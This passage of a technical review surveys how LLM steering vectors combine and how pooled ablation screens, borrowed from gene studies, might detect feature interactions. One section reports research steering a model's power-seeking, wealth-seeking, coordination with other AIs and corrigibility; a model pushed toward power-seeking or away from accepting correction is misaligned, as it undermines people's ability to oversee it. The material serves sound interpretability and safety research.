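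Early results were discouraging. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots tried steering with the sum of several vectors for safety-related concepts in 2024, and mostly failed. That year, Cao and colleagues had partial success adding vectors for wealth-seeking and power-seeking at a single layer. Stolfo and colleagues later combined two instruction-following constraints by applying their vectors at different layers, but only in a side experiment on one model. Nobody found the cause of the failures, and many researchers stopped simply adding vectors and instead trained extra parameters to combine behaviours.

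### A pair whose effects add

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success at combining steering vectors. They made ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. They added the vectors at layer 20, where most of them worked best, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers for each trait from 0 to 100. The table shows their results for the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors at strength 1, with the interaction calculated from the four scores.

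| Trait scored | Neither vector | Inventive only | Nervous only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 87.9 | −0.3 |
| nervous | 13.0 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 44.8 | −0.6 |
| careless | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

Carelessness was a side effect, mostly of the nervous vector. Adding the vectors' separate effects of 0.7 and 7.7 to the baseline of 2.8 gives exactly the 11.2 measured with both applied. The exact match must be partly luck, since similar scores elsewhere in the paper are uncertain by about a point. The pair was also an easy test, because only one of the two vectors has a sizeable effect on each of the three traits, which left little chance for interference.

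In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. The score for being outgoing changed by at most 1.2 points, and they concluded that the vectors are causally independent. But the compassionate vector's effect on compassion seemed to depend on the outgoing vector. Reversing the compassionate vector alone lowered compassion from 90.8 to 71.8, a loss of 19.0 points. With the outgoing vector also present, the same reversal lowered it from 91.0 to 85.3, a loss of only 5.7.

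That is an interaction of +13.3, even though the outgoing vector alone barely changes compassion. The two sets of scores come from separate experiments that may have used different questions, so the comparison needs to be repeated in a single run. If the result holds, the same paper contains one pair of vectors whose effects add almost exactly and another pair whose effects clearly don't.

### Effects that add and still miss the target

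In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warm without being sycophantic, as a therapy assistant should be. They subtracted a sycophancy vector and added a warmth vector. Scores are percentages, and a higher score means more of the trait.

| Trait scored | Neither edit | Less sycophancy only | More warmth only | Both | Predicted from single effects |
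|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | 45.5 |
| warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 |

With both vectors applied, warmth falls to less than half its original level, which is almost what adding their separate effects predicts. The sycophancy vector alone removes 35 points of warmth, and the warmth vector can restore only 4.5. Ogasawara and colleagues describe this as the two traits interfering, but it is a side effect of one vector, and measuring warmth under each edit alone would have predicted it. The interaction for sycophancy is larger, at +6.0. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions, so a 6-point difference may be noise.

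### Vectors that are already at their limit

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found losses with every method they tried for combining two vectors. Their study is easy to compare with *PERSONA* because it uses the same judge, the same basic method for making vectors, and, for one of its two models, the same model. The traits they studied are writing styles, such as using rhetorical questions, emojis or a screenplay format.

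The two studies differ mainly in how strongly they applied the vectors. Feng and colleagues added each vector once, at its original length. Subbiah and colleagues tried multiples from about 1 to 5 at two layers, and kept the setting that gave the strongest style while average coherence stayed at 75 or above out of 100. Many of their vectors were therefore already close to the strength at which the text becomes incoherent. The table shows how far the average trait score fell when they combined two vectors, followed by the coherence of the text.

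| How they combined the pair | Strength of each vector | Qwen: fall, coherence | Llama: fall, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| summed after removing the overlap | full | 28.5, 37 | 15.7, 56 |
| at different layers | full | 26.6, 41 | 18.9, 48 |
| averaged | half | 29.9, 48 | 19.9, 65 |
| set to equal length and averaged, layer 16 | fixed | 40.1, 97 | 25.7, 95 |
| set to equal length and averaged, layer 20 | fixed | 20.1, 76 | 22.7, 88 |

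When two vectors had worked best at different layers, the summing and plain averaging methods applied each one at its own layer and at full strength.

The losses are in points on the 100-point scale, though the paper describes them as a reduction of at least 15%. The smallest loss, 15.7 points, is about 22% of the score with one vector.

Much of this loss can be explained without any interaction between the vectors. Averaging two vectors at the same layer halves the strength of each, which would weaken both traits even if their effects added perfectly. In the equal-length methods, each vector in a pair is applied at about the length of an average vector, which is close to the strength in *PERSONA* and weaker than many of the tuned settings. With four vectors, each is applied at half that length. The lower strength probably explains why the traits faded and coherence rose as the researchers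 added more vectors.

The full-strength methods lost coherence instead. The tuning let each vector lower coherence to 75 on its own. If unsteered text scores close to 100, two vectors at that limit would lower it to about 50 if their effects simply added. The measured scores were 37 to 56. Garbled text may also show less of any style. Destructive interactions are still possible, but they can't be calculated from these results because the paper doesn't report how each vector alone changes the other's trait.

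Sometimes one trait dominated. When Subbiah and colleagues averaged pairs of vectors in Llama, the first trait scored 61.9 on average and the second 42.8. With four vectors, most methods left no measurable trace of the requested styles in emails and summaries. Several of the vectors lost much of their effect on these tasks even when used alone, so the number of vectors isn't the only cause.

The outcome for a pair of traits also depends on whether each comes naturally to the model or appears only with steering, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits. In one model, steering raised the score for exaggeration by 42 points on average but lowered the score for respectfulness by 1.6. In *PERSONA*, the "dependable" vector raised its own trait only from 93.5 to 93.7. Two such vectors would seem to combine perfectly because the model already shows both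 traits without steering.

### Giving each vector its own layer

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* starts from the suspicion that earlier combinations failed because of badly chosen layers and strengths. It uses two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A language vector is the model's average activation on sentences in, say, German, minus its average on English ones. The conciseness vector comes from comparing prompts with and without a request such as "Be concise". Every vector is scaled to length 1, so that the coefficient alone sets the strength.

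They first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language steering worked best in early layers (layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B), and conciseness steering worked best nearer the middle (layer 14). They then applied both vectors at once without changing these settings.

The researchers scored each combination on the share of answers in the right language, how much shorter the answers became, and how relevant they were. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three, which a single low value pulls down sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the model to answer briefly and in the target language.

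On average, steering for language and conciseness together generally did worse than the prompt, and results varied a lot between languages. Language steering combined with a vector that makes refusals less likely beat the prompt in all four models. All three vectors together also beat it in all four, with even more variation. In these two cases, though, the prompt is a weak standard because models often still refuse when a prompt merely asks them not to, so beating it doesn't show that the vectors kept their separate effects.

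We also can't tell from these results whether using separate layers made the difference, because the language and conciseness vectors were never added at the same layer. In the three-vector edit, two vectors shared a layer in every model, and the combination still beat the prompt. Subbiah and colleagues got less coherent text when they added vectors at different layers than when they averaged them at one layer, but the vectors at different layers were also stronger.

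Subtracting the German score with the language vector alone from the German score with both vectors would show whether conciseness steering weakens language steering. This difference equals the interaction because, without a language vector, the model answers English prompts in English and scores about zero for German, with or without the conciseness vector. The harmonic mean can't replace this comparison because it includes an extra score when conciseness is added, so it can fall even if the language and relevance scores stay the same.

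Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about applying vectors at separate layers. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, they argue that vectors trained on unsteered activations fail when applied in sequence, because each one changes the activations that reach the next. This is plausible because, although a steering vector adds the same amount to any activations, later layers may respond differently to the sum.

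Their evidence is thin, however. They leave the plain sequence of vectors out of their main test of a three-trait personality because, they say, its text collapses before the traits change. They also chose strengths that gave the largest effect while keeping the model's uncertainty about the next token (its perplexity) within 50% of normal. So, like Subbiah and colleagues, they were combining vectors at strengths already close to the point where the text degrades.

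Many vectors can be applied at once without making the text incoherent. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) applied seven or eight vectors for unwanted conversational traits, each at its own layer. Single vectors at strength 2 had already made the text incoherent. For the joint edit, they used strengths of 1 to 1.5 and removed the parts of each vector outside the main directions of ordinary activations. All eight trait scores rose in Llama-3.1-8B, while the coherence of single answers fell only from 96 to between 89 and 93.

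At the setting Chia and colleagues chose for the strongest traits, a small Qwen model's coherence was 78 in single answers but averaged 42 over conversations of 20 turns. A test that uses only single answers could miss this drop.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Vectors at once | Strength | Layers | Main scores | Tests additivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 2 | original length | one | trait ratings | yes, for one pair |
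| Ogasawara and colleagues | 2 | up to where the single effect peaks | one | choice between two answers | yes, from the reported scores |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 2 to 4 | strongest coherent setting, or an average | one or two | trait and coherence ratings | no |
| *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* | 2 or 3 | unit length, best of five strengths | two | harmonic mean | no |
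| Hoppe and colleagues | 3 | strongest stable setting | several | personality ratings, perplexity | no |
| Chia and colleagues | 7 or 8 | 1 to 1.5, after trimming | several | trait and coherence ratings | no |

Conflict between steering vectors seems to depend more on their strength than on the number of vectors or layers. The approximation for small edits supports this, since interactions grow faster than single effects as both vectors get stronger. A pair whose effects add well at strength 1 could therefore fail badly at strength 3. The sixteen directions that combined poorly on MMLU-Pro aren't directly comparable, since they were scored on exam accuracy.

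No study in the table varies strength, layer and scaling separately. A fairer test would apply one pair of vectors at one layer and then at two, repeat this at several strengths, and report every score with neither vector, each vector alone, and both together.

### Does a low cosine predict success?

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* suggests that vectors may have to be nearly orthogonal to combine well. The language, conciseness and refusal vectors all had cosines close to zero with one another, except that language and conciseness overlapped slightly in late layers. That pair also did worse than the prompt. In one model, the two languages that lost the most when combined with the refusal vector were those whose vectors overlapped with it most in late layers.

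This is weak evidence, since the cosines vary so little. Also, the overlap appears in late layers, but the researchers added the vectors in early and middle ones. The overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may partly reflect the number of tokens.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested a much wider range of cosines. They varied the strength of one vector from −1 to 1 and recorded the range of its trait's score, once with a second vector at −1 and once with it at +1. If the effects added, the two ranges would be equal. The score is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer, so the nonlinear conversion from logits to probabilities can't cause a difference between the ranges. Here "corrigibility" means accepting correction, "coordination" means siding with other AI systems, and "myopia" means preferring short-term rewards.

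| Trait varied and scored | Second vector | Cosine | Range, second at −1 | Range, second at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power-seeking | coordination | 0.87 | 0.77 | 2.28 |
| corrigibility | power-seeking | 0.75 | 2.78 | 2.55 |
| power-seeking | corrigibility | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.77 |
| power-seeking | wealth-seeking | 0.73 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| corrigibility | wealth-seeking | 0.30 | 5.32 | 4.86 |
| wealth-seeking | myopia | 0.03 | 1.93 | 1.20 |

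Nearly parallel vectors can interact because together they push the activation too far in one direction. Ogasawara and colleagues set a strength of 1 at about the point where a vector's own effect peaks, and beyond that point the score may level off or fall. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.87 move the activation 1.87 times as far along each vector's direction as one vector does, which is well past the peak. Someone might have predicted this interaction by testing one of the vectors alone at almost double strength.

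The cosine between two vectors still doesn't reliably predict how much switching one affects the other's range. Switching the power-seeking vector from −1 to +1 hardly changes the range for corrigibility, while switching the corrigibility vector more than doubles the range for power-seeking, although the cosine is 0.75 in both cases. The vectors for wealth-seeking and myopia are almost perpendicular, yet switching the myopia vector shrinks the range for wealth-seeking by more than a third. Methods such as ORBIT that make vectors orthogonal therefore can't be expected to remove every interaction.

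### Extracting a joint direction

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, started with the combination rather than the single vectors. A language model wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. Each model under study played these characters and answered a questionnaire about eight tendencies from Jung's theory of personality, such as exploring possibilities or checking logical consistency. The theory is controversial among psychologists, but the researchers use it only as a set of labels.

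To get a direction for one tendency, Zai and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the ten lowest-scoring characters from that of the ten highest-scoring ones. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and did the same. They then looked for the combination of the single directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that came closest to the joint direction $u_{12}$:

$$u_{12} = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + r$$

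The joint direction has length 1, and $r$ is the part of it that no combination of the two single directions can produce. Over twelve pairs, the average length of $r$ was 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. With unrelated single directions instead, the average lengths were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38.

The fitted combination is close to the joint direction, although Zai and colleagues call the missing part substantial. Because $r$ is perpendicular to the combination, a length of 0.38 means that the combination and the joint direction have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.38^2} = 0.92$. Some of the gap may be sampling noise, since each direction comes from only 20 characters. Extracting the same joint direction from different characters would show how much. One pair, introverted sensing with extraverted intuition, was a clear exception, with a missing part of 0.60 to 0.68 in all three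 models.

The best weights were often unequal. In Llama, they were 0.93 for the logical analysis vector and 0.25 for the exploring possibilities vector. Two vectors that fail when added at equal strength might therefore work better at other weights.

Steering with the joint direction for that pair changed both questionnaire scores. But Zai and colleagues never steered with the fitted combination, so it is unknown whether the missing part affects behaviour. Comparing the joint direction, the fitted combination and an equal sum, all at the same length, would show whether it does.

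## How can many features be screened without testing every pair?

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds to ablate a set of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and score the model on 120 exam questions. At that speed, testing every pair of features once would take a GPU seven years, and the results would apply to only one set of prompts. Geneticists have the same problem, and they deal with it by perturbing genes in random combinations and then separating the effects with statistics.

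### Pooled gene screens

In a pooled screen, many cells grow together and each receives a random perturbation. Perturb-seq is a pooled screen that measures each cell individually. A short piece of RNA called a guide enters the cell and directs the CRISPR machinery to disable one gene or reduce its activity. The experimenters then isolate the cells in droplets and sequence their RNA. The sequences show which guide each cell received and how active thousands of its genes are.

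In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) applied this method to nearly 10,000 genes and kept data from more than 2.5 million human cells. About 31% of the perturbations changed overall gene activity, compared with 2% of control guides that target no gene. The team discarded cells with guides for two different genes, the only cells that could reveal an interaction.

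Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, created such cells on purpose. They perturbed 598 genes in human immune cells responding to a bacterial molecule. In one version, guide-pooling, they exposed the cells to so much virus that many took up several guides. In another, cell-pooling, they put several cells in each droplet and measured the mixture. Cell-pooling saves money, but it isn't designed to find interactions because each cell usually has only one perturbation.

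### Why a few random combinations can be enough

If exactly one of 16,384 features affects a score, 14 runs are enough to find it, while testing the features one at a time could take thousands. Each feature is numbered from 0 to 16,383 in binary, using 14 digits. The first run ablates every feature whose first digit is 1, the second ablates every feature whose second digit is 1, and so on. The score changes in exactly those runs where the responsible feature's digit is 1, so writing 1 for each run that changed the score and 0 for each run that didn't gives the feature's number.

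With $k$ responsible features, the results overlap and are harder to read, but the number of runs grows only in proportion to $k \log n$, where $n$ is the number of features. Random subsets work about as well as carefully designed ones. The experimenter then looks for a small set of effects that explains all the results, usually with a regression called LASSO:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{r}\Big(\Delta_r - \sum_i x_{ri}\,\beta_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

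Here $\Delta_r$ is the change in score in run $r$, $x_{ri}$ is 1 if that run ablates feature $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_i$ is the feature's estimated effect. The last term penalises every nonzero effect, so most estimates are exactly zero. If 50 of the 16,384 features matter, $k \log n$ is about 485 with natural logarithms. The number of runs needed is a multiple of this, and the multiple depends on the noise.

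This approach no longer reduces the number of samples when many features matter. If 31% of them affected the score, $k \log n$ would be about 49,000, three times the number needed to test each feature alone. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the fact that genes respond in groups. Their method first compresses the activity of all the measured genes into ten shared patterns, using a version of principal component analysis that keeps most entries at zero. It then runs a LASSO regression for each pattern to find which perturbations change it. Finally, it multiplies the two results to get the effect of each perturbation on each gene. The number of samples needed depends on how many patterns there are and how many perturbations affect any one of them, and both can stay small even if most perturbations have some effect.

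### What the compressed screen found

The guide-pooled screen gave similar single effects to a conventional one. Among 5,836 significant effects, the signs matched in 92% of cases, and the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.80. The method assumes that effects add on a log scale, and Yao and colleagues conclude from this agreement that the assumption holds well enough for estimating single effects.

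The reported cost saving over earlier methods was roughly tenfold, but most of it came from the statistical analysis. To match the guide-pooled screen, a conventional screen needed about twice as many cells with the same analysis and about eleven times as many with older analyses. The cells used for this comparison had at least three guides each, and accuracy was best with four or more, so putting more guides in each cell might save more.

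But the screen found no significant interactions among the 178,503 possible pairs of its 598 genes, even when the team accepted a false discovery rate of 50%. It had too few cells to detect interactions. Only 8,448 cells had three or more guides. Even if each of those had five, they would contain about 84,000 pairs in total, so most of the possible pairs probably never occurred.

The team grouped the genes into 490 overlapping modules by known function and estimated one average interaction per module, which gave each estimate more data. Three modules had significant interactions. In one, which covers an inflammation signal called TNF, a single perturbation reduced inflammatory activity, and adding a second reduced it by less than additivity predicts. The much larger conventional screen found no interactions, and neither screen found any between different modules.

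Experimenters could group features in the same way, for example by the direction of their decoder vectors. But averaging over a group can hide interactions, just as averaging over backgrounds can.

### A pooled screen for features

A similar design for an SAE would have five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and about 100 features that are active on them.
2. Draw random subsets of these features and ablate each subset in its own run.
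3. Record many scores in each run, such as the logits of several answers or ratings of several behaviours.
4. Fit one coefficient per feature and one per pair to most of the runs.
5. Predict the remaining runs, and compare the errors with those of simpler models.

The simpler models in the last step should include the summed single effects, a fitted additive model, and an additive model followed by a curve. Without the model that includes a curve, a curved scale could be mistaken for thousands of separate pair interactions. Measuring the single effects takes 100 extra runs, each with one feature ablated.

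Some parts of the screening are easier with features than with genes. The experimenters choose exactly which features to remove, and each removal is complete. Running the same prompt with the same edit gives practically the same logits, whereas two cells with the same guide RNA can differ a lot. If the behaviours tend to change together, as they did in the cross-effect matrix for steering vectors, the compression step should also help with features.

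The number of runs depends mostly on how many coefficients the model has:

| Features | Constant and single effects | With all pairs | With all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17 | 137 | 697 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| 16,384 | 16,385 | 134 million | 733 billion |

An ordinary regression needs at least one run per coefficient and usually more. At the ratio Ma and colleagues used for 16 features (256 runs for 137 coefficients), 100 features would require almost 10,000 runs, or under five hours at 1.7 seconds each. The full dictionary would take about 14 years, so screening it is practical only if most interactions are zero. Each run would take far longer than 1.7 seconds if it involved rating long answers on many behaviours.

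### How much to remove at once

The most important choice in a pooled design is what share of the features to remove in each run. This table shows the trade-off for 100 features and 10,000 runs:

| Share removed | Features removed per run | Runs that remove a given pair together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20% | 20 | 400 |
| 5% | 5 | 25 |

Removing half the features gives the most information about pairs, but it may damage the model so badly that every run gets the same low score. Removing 5% does less damage, but then only 25 runs remove both features in any given pair.

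Removing a large share of rows in each run also makes it easier to find components that back each other up. For the two DNABERT-2 rows described earlier, removing row 264 raised the loss by 0.02 when row 294 was intact and by 2.03 when row 294 was already removed. In a pooled experiment that removes each row half the time, the average effect of removing row 264 would be about 1.03 if the other rows made no difference, so its importance would be obvious even without a pair term. If each run removed only 5% of rows, the average effect would be 0.12, six times the effect of removing row 264 alone but much easier to miss than 1.03.

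Even a mild ablation can produce activations that the model never encounters in normal use. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) make this point in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* about setting weights to zero, which removes a component but also shifts the activations in a systematic direction. Some interactions found in a heavily pooled screen may therefore exist only in heavily damaged models. Replacing each feature's strength with its average instead of zero may help, but only testing the pair directly in an otherwise intact model can show whether the interaction matters there.

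The assumption that most pairs don't interact may also fail. If 4% of the 134 million feature pairs interacted, the same share as in the yeast map, $k \log n$ would be about 100 million tests, not far short of testing every pair. Normalisation also makes nearly all features interact slightly. A sparse method can still work if a few interactions are large and the rest are small enough to treat as noise, but nobody has measured whether interactions follow this pattern across a whole dictionary.

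Interactions can also bias the estimated effects of single features. Yao and colleagues argue that this happens only if the interactions are strongly skewed toward positive or negative values. Self-repair could cause such a skew in a language model, because it makes components matter more when others are missing.

### Earlier pooled ablations in neural networks

Researchers already use parts of this design on neural networks. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry's method, COAR, removes random sets of components and fits one coefficient per component to the results, separately for each input. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they used 100,000 runs that each removed 5% of the filters. On new random sets of the same size, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured scores, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of removing each filter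 alone.

COAR still beat the summed single effects when fitted to a fifth of the data, or 20,000 runs, which is fewer than it takes to remove each filter once. Measuring random combinations is therefore a better way to predict the effect of removing many components at random than measuring every component alone. But as with other fitted additive models, the coefficients may be a poor guide to small edits in an intact model.

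The coefficients were accurate enough to choose useful joint edits. Shah and colleagues removed eight filters from ResNet-50, which reduced its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy.

The method also worked on two language models, with an average correlation of 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.66 for Phi-2. For Phi-2, this means the additive model explains only about 44% of the variance. Some of the rest may come from interactions and some from error in estimating 55,552 coefficients from 100,000 runs. COAR can't separate these two sources because it has no pair terms.

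Two newer studies do the same with attention heads and far fewer runs. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) looks for heads that matter when one language model passes its internal state to another. It uses 200 random subsets of 1,152 heads and describes its additive model as a way to rank heads, without assuming that they act independently. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a slower method, which removes each head in turn, selects the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats. Finding five important heads among 1,000 this way takes about 5,000 evaluations. The paper's faster method assumes that few heads are important and that their effects add up.

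### Searching for interactions directly

*SPEX* (2025) searches for interactions directly. It was designed for the words of a prompt, which its developers call features, and it hides words instead of editing activations. It writes the model's score as a Walsh expansion and assumes that nearly all the coefficients are zero. It chooses in advance which words to hide in each run, using ideas from error-correcting codes. This lets it find the large coefficients without listing all the possible ones, and it can handle more than 1,000 words.

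SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five words out of 100. That is far fewer than the roughly 79 million possible groups, but it is still a lot of runs for a large model. The SPEX paper warns that the method can fail if the interactions aren't sparse. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It adds that the human annotations used to check one dataset's results only list important words, so they can't confirm that the words interact.

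ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Butler and colleagues saw this pattern in two tasks, where over 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one word from an important group were also important. Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they split the data on one variable at a time. The method hides random sets of words, fits a series of small decision trees to the scores, and calculates the Walsh coefficients of the fitted trees exactly. About 200 coefficients were usually enough to summarise the result.

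This shortcut can still find two components that are perfect backups for each other if each run removes half the components. If the score falls from 1 to 0 only when both are removed, the two single coefficients and the pair coefficient are all −1/4. The shortcut is more likely to miss a pair in which each edit raises the score or lowers it by the same amount, depending on whether the other edit is also made, because both single coefficients are then zero. In simulations without the nested structure, the trees did poorly.

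Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to components inside a model. They took the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy on history questions after removing each of 5,000 random subsets of heads. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the fitted ProxySPEX model to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, these heads gave higher accuracy than those chosen using an additive LASSO model, at the beginning, middle and end of the network. The terms for interactions between two or more heads therefore contained useful information.

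Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that SAE features usually become more additive towards the end of the network. The two studies removed different things and scored the results differently, so both findings could be right.

But one step in the head experiment also creates interactions by itself. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. Suppose a layer has four heads that contribute 3, 1, 0 and 0 to a score that adds them.

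| Heads removed | Score without rescaling | Score with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| first | 1 | 1.33 |
| second | 3 | 4 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling changes the interaction from zero to −1.33, although the heads don't affect each other. Some of the reported interactions within layers may therefore come from rescaling. It doesn't obviously explain why those interactions grow with depth, since the team rescaled the heads in all three parts of the network.

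The table compares how much information these designs collect about pairs. The last column is the expected number of runs that remove both features in a given pair.

| Study | Components | Runs | Share removed | Runs per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% | 250 |
| Shah and colleagues, GPT-2 | 64,512 rows of weights | 200,000 | 2.5% | 125 |
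| *See What I See, Know What I Think* | 1,152 heads | 200 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Butler and colleagues | 96 heads | 5,000 | about 50% | 1,250 |
| Ma and colleagues | 16 SAE features | 384 per prompt | about 50% | 96 |

Only the last two studies fitted pair terms, and only Ma and colleagues used SAE features. A screen of 100 features would be about the size of the attention-head experiment, so it looks feasible with current methods. The ResNet-50 data would also be interesting to reanalyse, since they contain every pair many times.

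### Predicting pairs that nobody has measured

Even a good screen leaves most pairs in a large dictionary untested, so it would be useful to predict their effects from the pairs and single edits already measured. Biologists have tried this with genes for several years. Lotfollahi, Klimovskaia Susmelj and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting cellular responses to complex perturbations in high‐throughput screens*, trained a neural network called CPA on data from 105 single genes and 131 combinations. CPA learns a vector for each perturbation, adds the vectors for a combination, and converts the sum into predicted gene activity with a nonlinear decoder. The team used it to predict the effects of all 5,329 missing pairs, 97.6% of those possible. They warn that predictions may be spurious for a gene that appears in none of the training combinations.

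In *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, Gao (2026) tested whether such networks do better than adding the two single effects. The main test used the same dataset as CPA. For each of three random splits, Gao held out 25 pairs and trained each method on the other data, for a total of 75 evaluations. A second dataset provided 44 more pairs. The error is the average difference between predicted and measured gene activity.

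| Method | Error, first dataset | Better than adding, first dataset | Better than adding, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding the single effects | 0.0142 | – | – |
| ridge regression | 0.0118 | 60 of 75 | 18 of 44 |
| CPA | 0.0175 | 11 of 75 | 29 of 44 |
| transformer | 0.0215 | 8 of 75 | 20 of 44 |
| GEARS | 0.0336 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 44 |

GEARS is a neural network built for this task. It uses one graph that links genes with related functions and another that links genes whose activity rises and falls together. It never beat simple addition in either dataset. The second graph seems to cause much of the error, since removing it cut the error to 0.0228, but this is still higher than the error from simple addition.

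Ridge regression here is a fitted additive model, with one coefficient per gene for each output and a penalty that shrinks large coefficients, so its success doesn't come from learning interactions. It may have won because it was fitted to joint measurements as well as single ones, or because the shrinkage reduced noise. It won less than half the time in the second dataset, and in the first it did slightly worse than adding on the 20 genes that changed most in each pair.

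The networks failed even though there were interactions to learn. By Gao's measure, interactions amounted to 68% of the total effect in the first dataset. The networks made large corrections to the additive prediction, but these were usually wrong for new pairs.

### Disagreement with the additive prediction as a warning

Gao suggests using the size of these corrections to spot unreliable predictions. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the measured single effects and $f(A,B)$ is the network's prediction for the pair, the additive disagreement is

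$$\mathrm{AD}(A,B) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big|f_g(A,B) - (\delta_{A,g} + \delta_{B,g})\big|$$

where $G$ is the number of genes measured. For GEARS, the rank correlation between this number and the prediction error was 0.98. Gao also measured how well it detects failures, meaning predictions with unusually large errors. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher disagreement than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.990 when the error covered all genes.

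If two genes don't interact, the additive disagreement equals the prediction error by definition. GEARS had an average disagreement of 0.0344 and an average error of 0.0336, so the disagreement mostly measures how far GEARS is from the better prediction given by simple addition. Discarding the half of its predictions with the highest disagreement lowered the average error to 0.0207, but using simple addition for every pair gives an average error of 0.0142.

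The AUROC fell to 0.619 when the error covered only the 20 genes that changed most in each pair. The disagreement is an average over about 5,000 genes, so it can be small even if the prediction is badly wrong for a few important ones. Gao recommends calculating the disagreement on the outputs the user cares about. For feature edits, that would mean comparing predictions of, say, the refusal rate instead of averaging over every token in the vocabulary.

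Additive disagreement also can't detect an interaction that the predictor misses. If a method always predicts a pair's effect by adding the single effects, its disagreement is zero for every pair, even when removing both features does severe damage and removing either one alone is harmless.

A second warning signal is how far a predicted effect is from any effect already measured. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions for single genes that were missing from the training data for the cell type being tested. With one of the networks, the correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.37 over all test genes but only 0.09 for genes whose effects were unlike any in the training data. Users can't know the true effect in advance, but they can check how far the predicted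 effect is from its nearest measured neighbour. This distance had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.81 in magnitude, almost as high as the 0.88 for the distance calculated from the true effect. The study didn't test pairs, so it is unknown how well this signal works for interactions.

No published study seems to have tried either signal on edits to SAE features, and features may behave differently from genes. But the gene results are a good reason to distrust any learned predictor of feature pairs until it beats both summed single effects and a fitted additive model on pairs it hasn't seen. Measuring a pair also takes much less work in a language model than in a cell, so a predictor could be used just to choose which pairs to measure. Measuring the 10,000 pairs it rates most likely to interact would take under five hours.

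That would still miss interactions the predictor doesn't predict, so it makes sense to test some random pairs as well. Testing 1,000 pairs takes about half an hour. If none of them has a large interaction, then probably no more than about 0.3% of all pairs have one, but in a dictionary of 16,384 features that could still be 400,000 pairs.

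## How can the side effects of a joint edit be reduced?

Many different edits have nearly the same effect on a target behaviour, so an experimenter can look for one that disturbs other behaviours less. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random direction perpendicular to the vector changed the target trait by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. The test measured only the target trait, so the random directions may have had side effects.

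### Finding the least damaging edit

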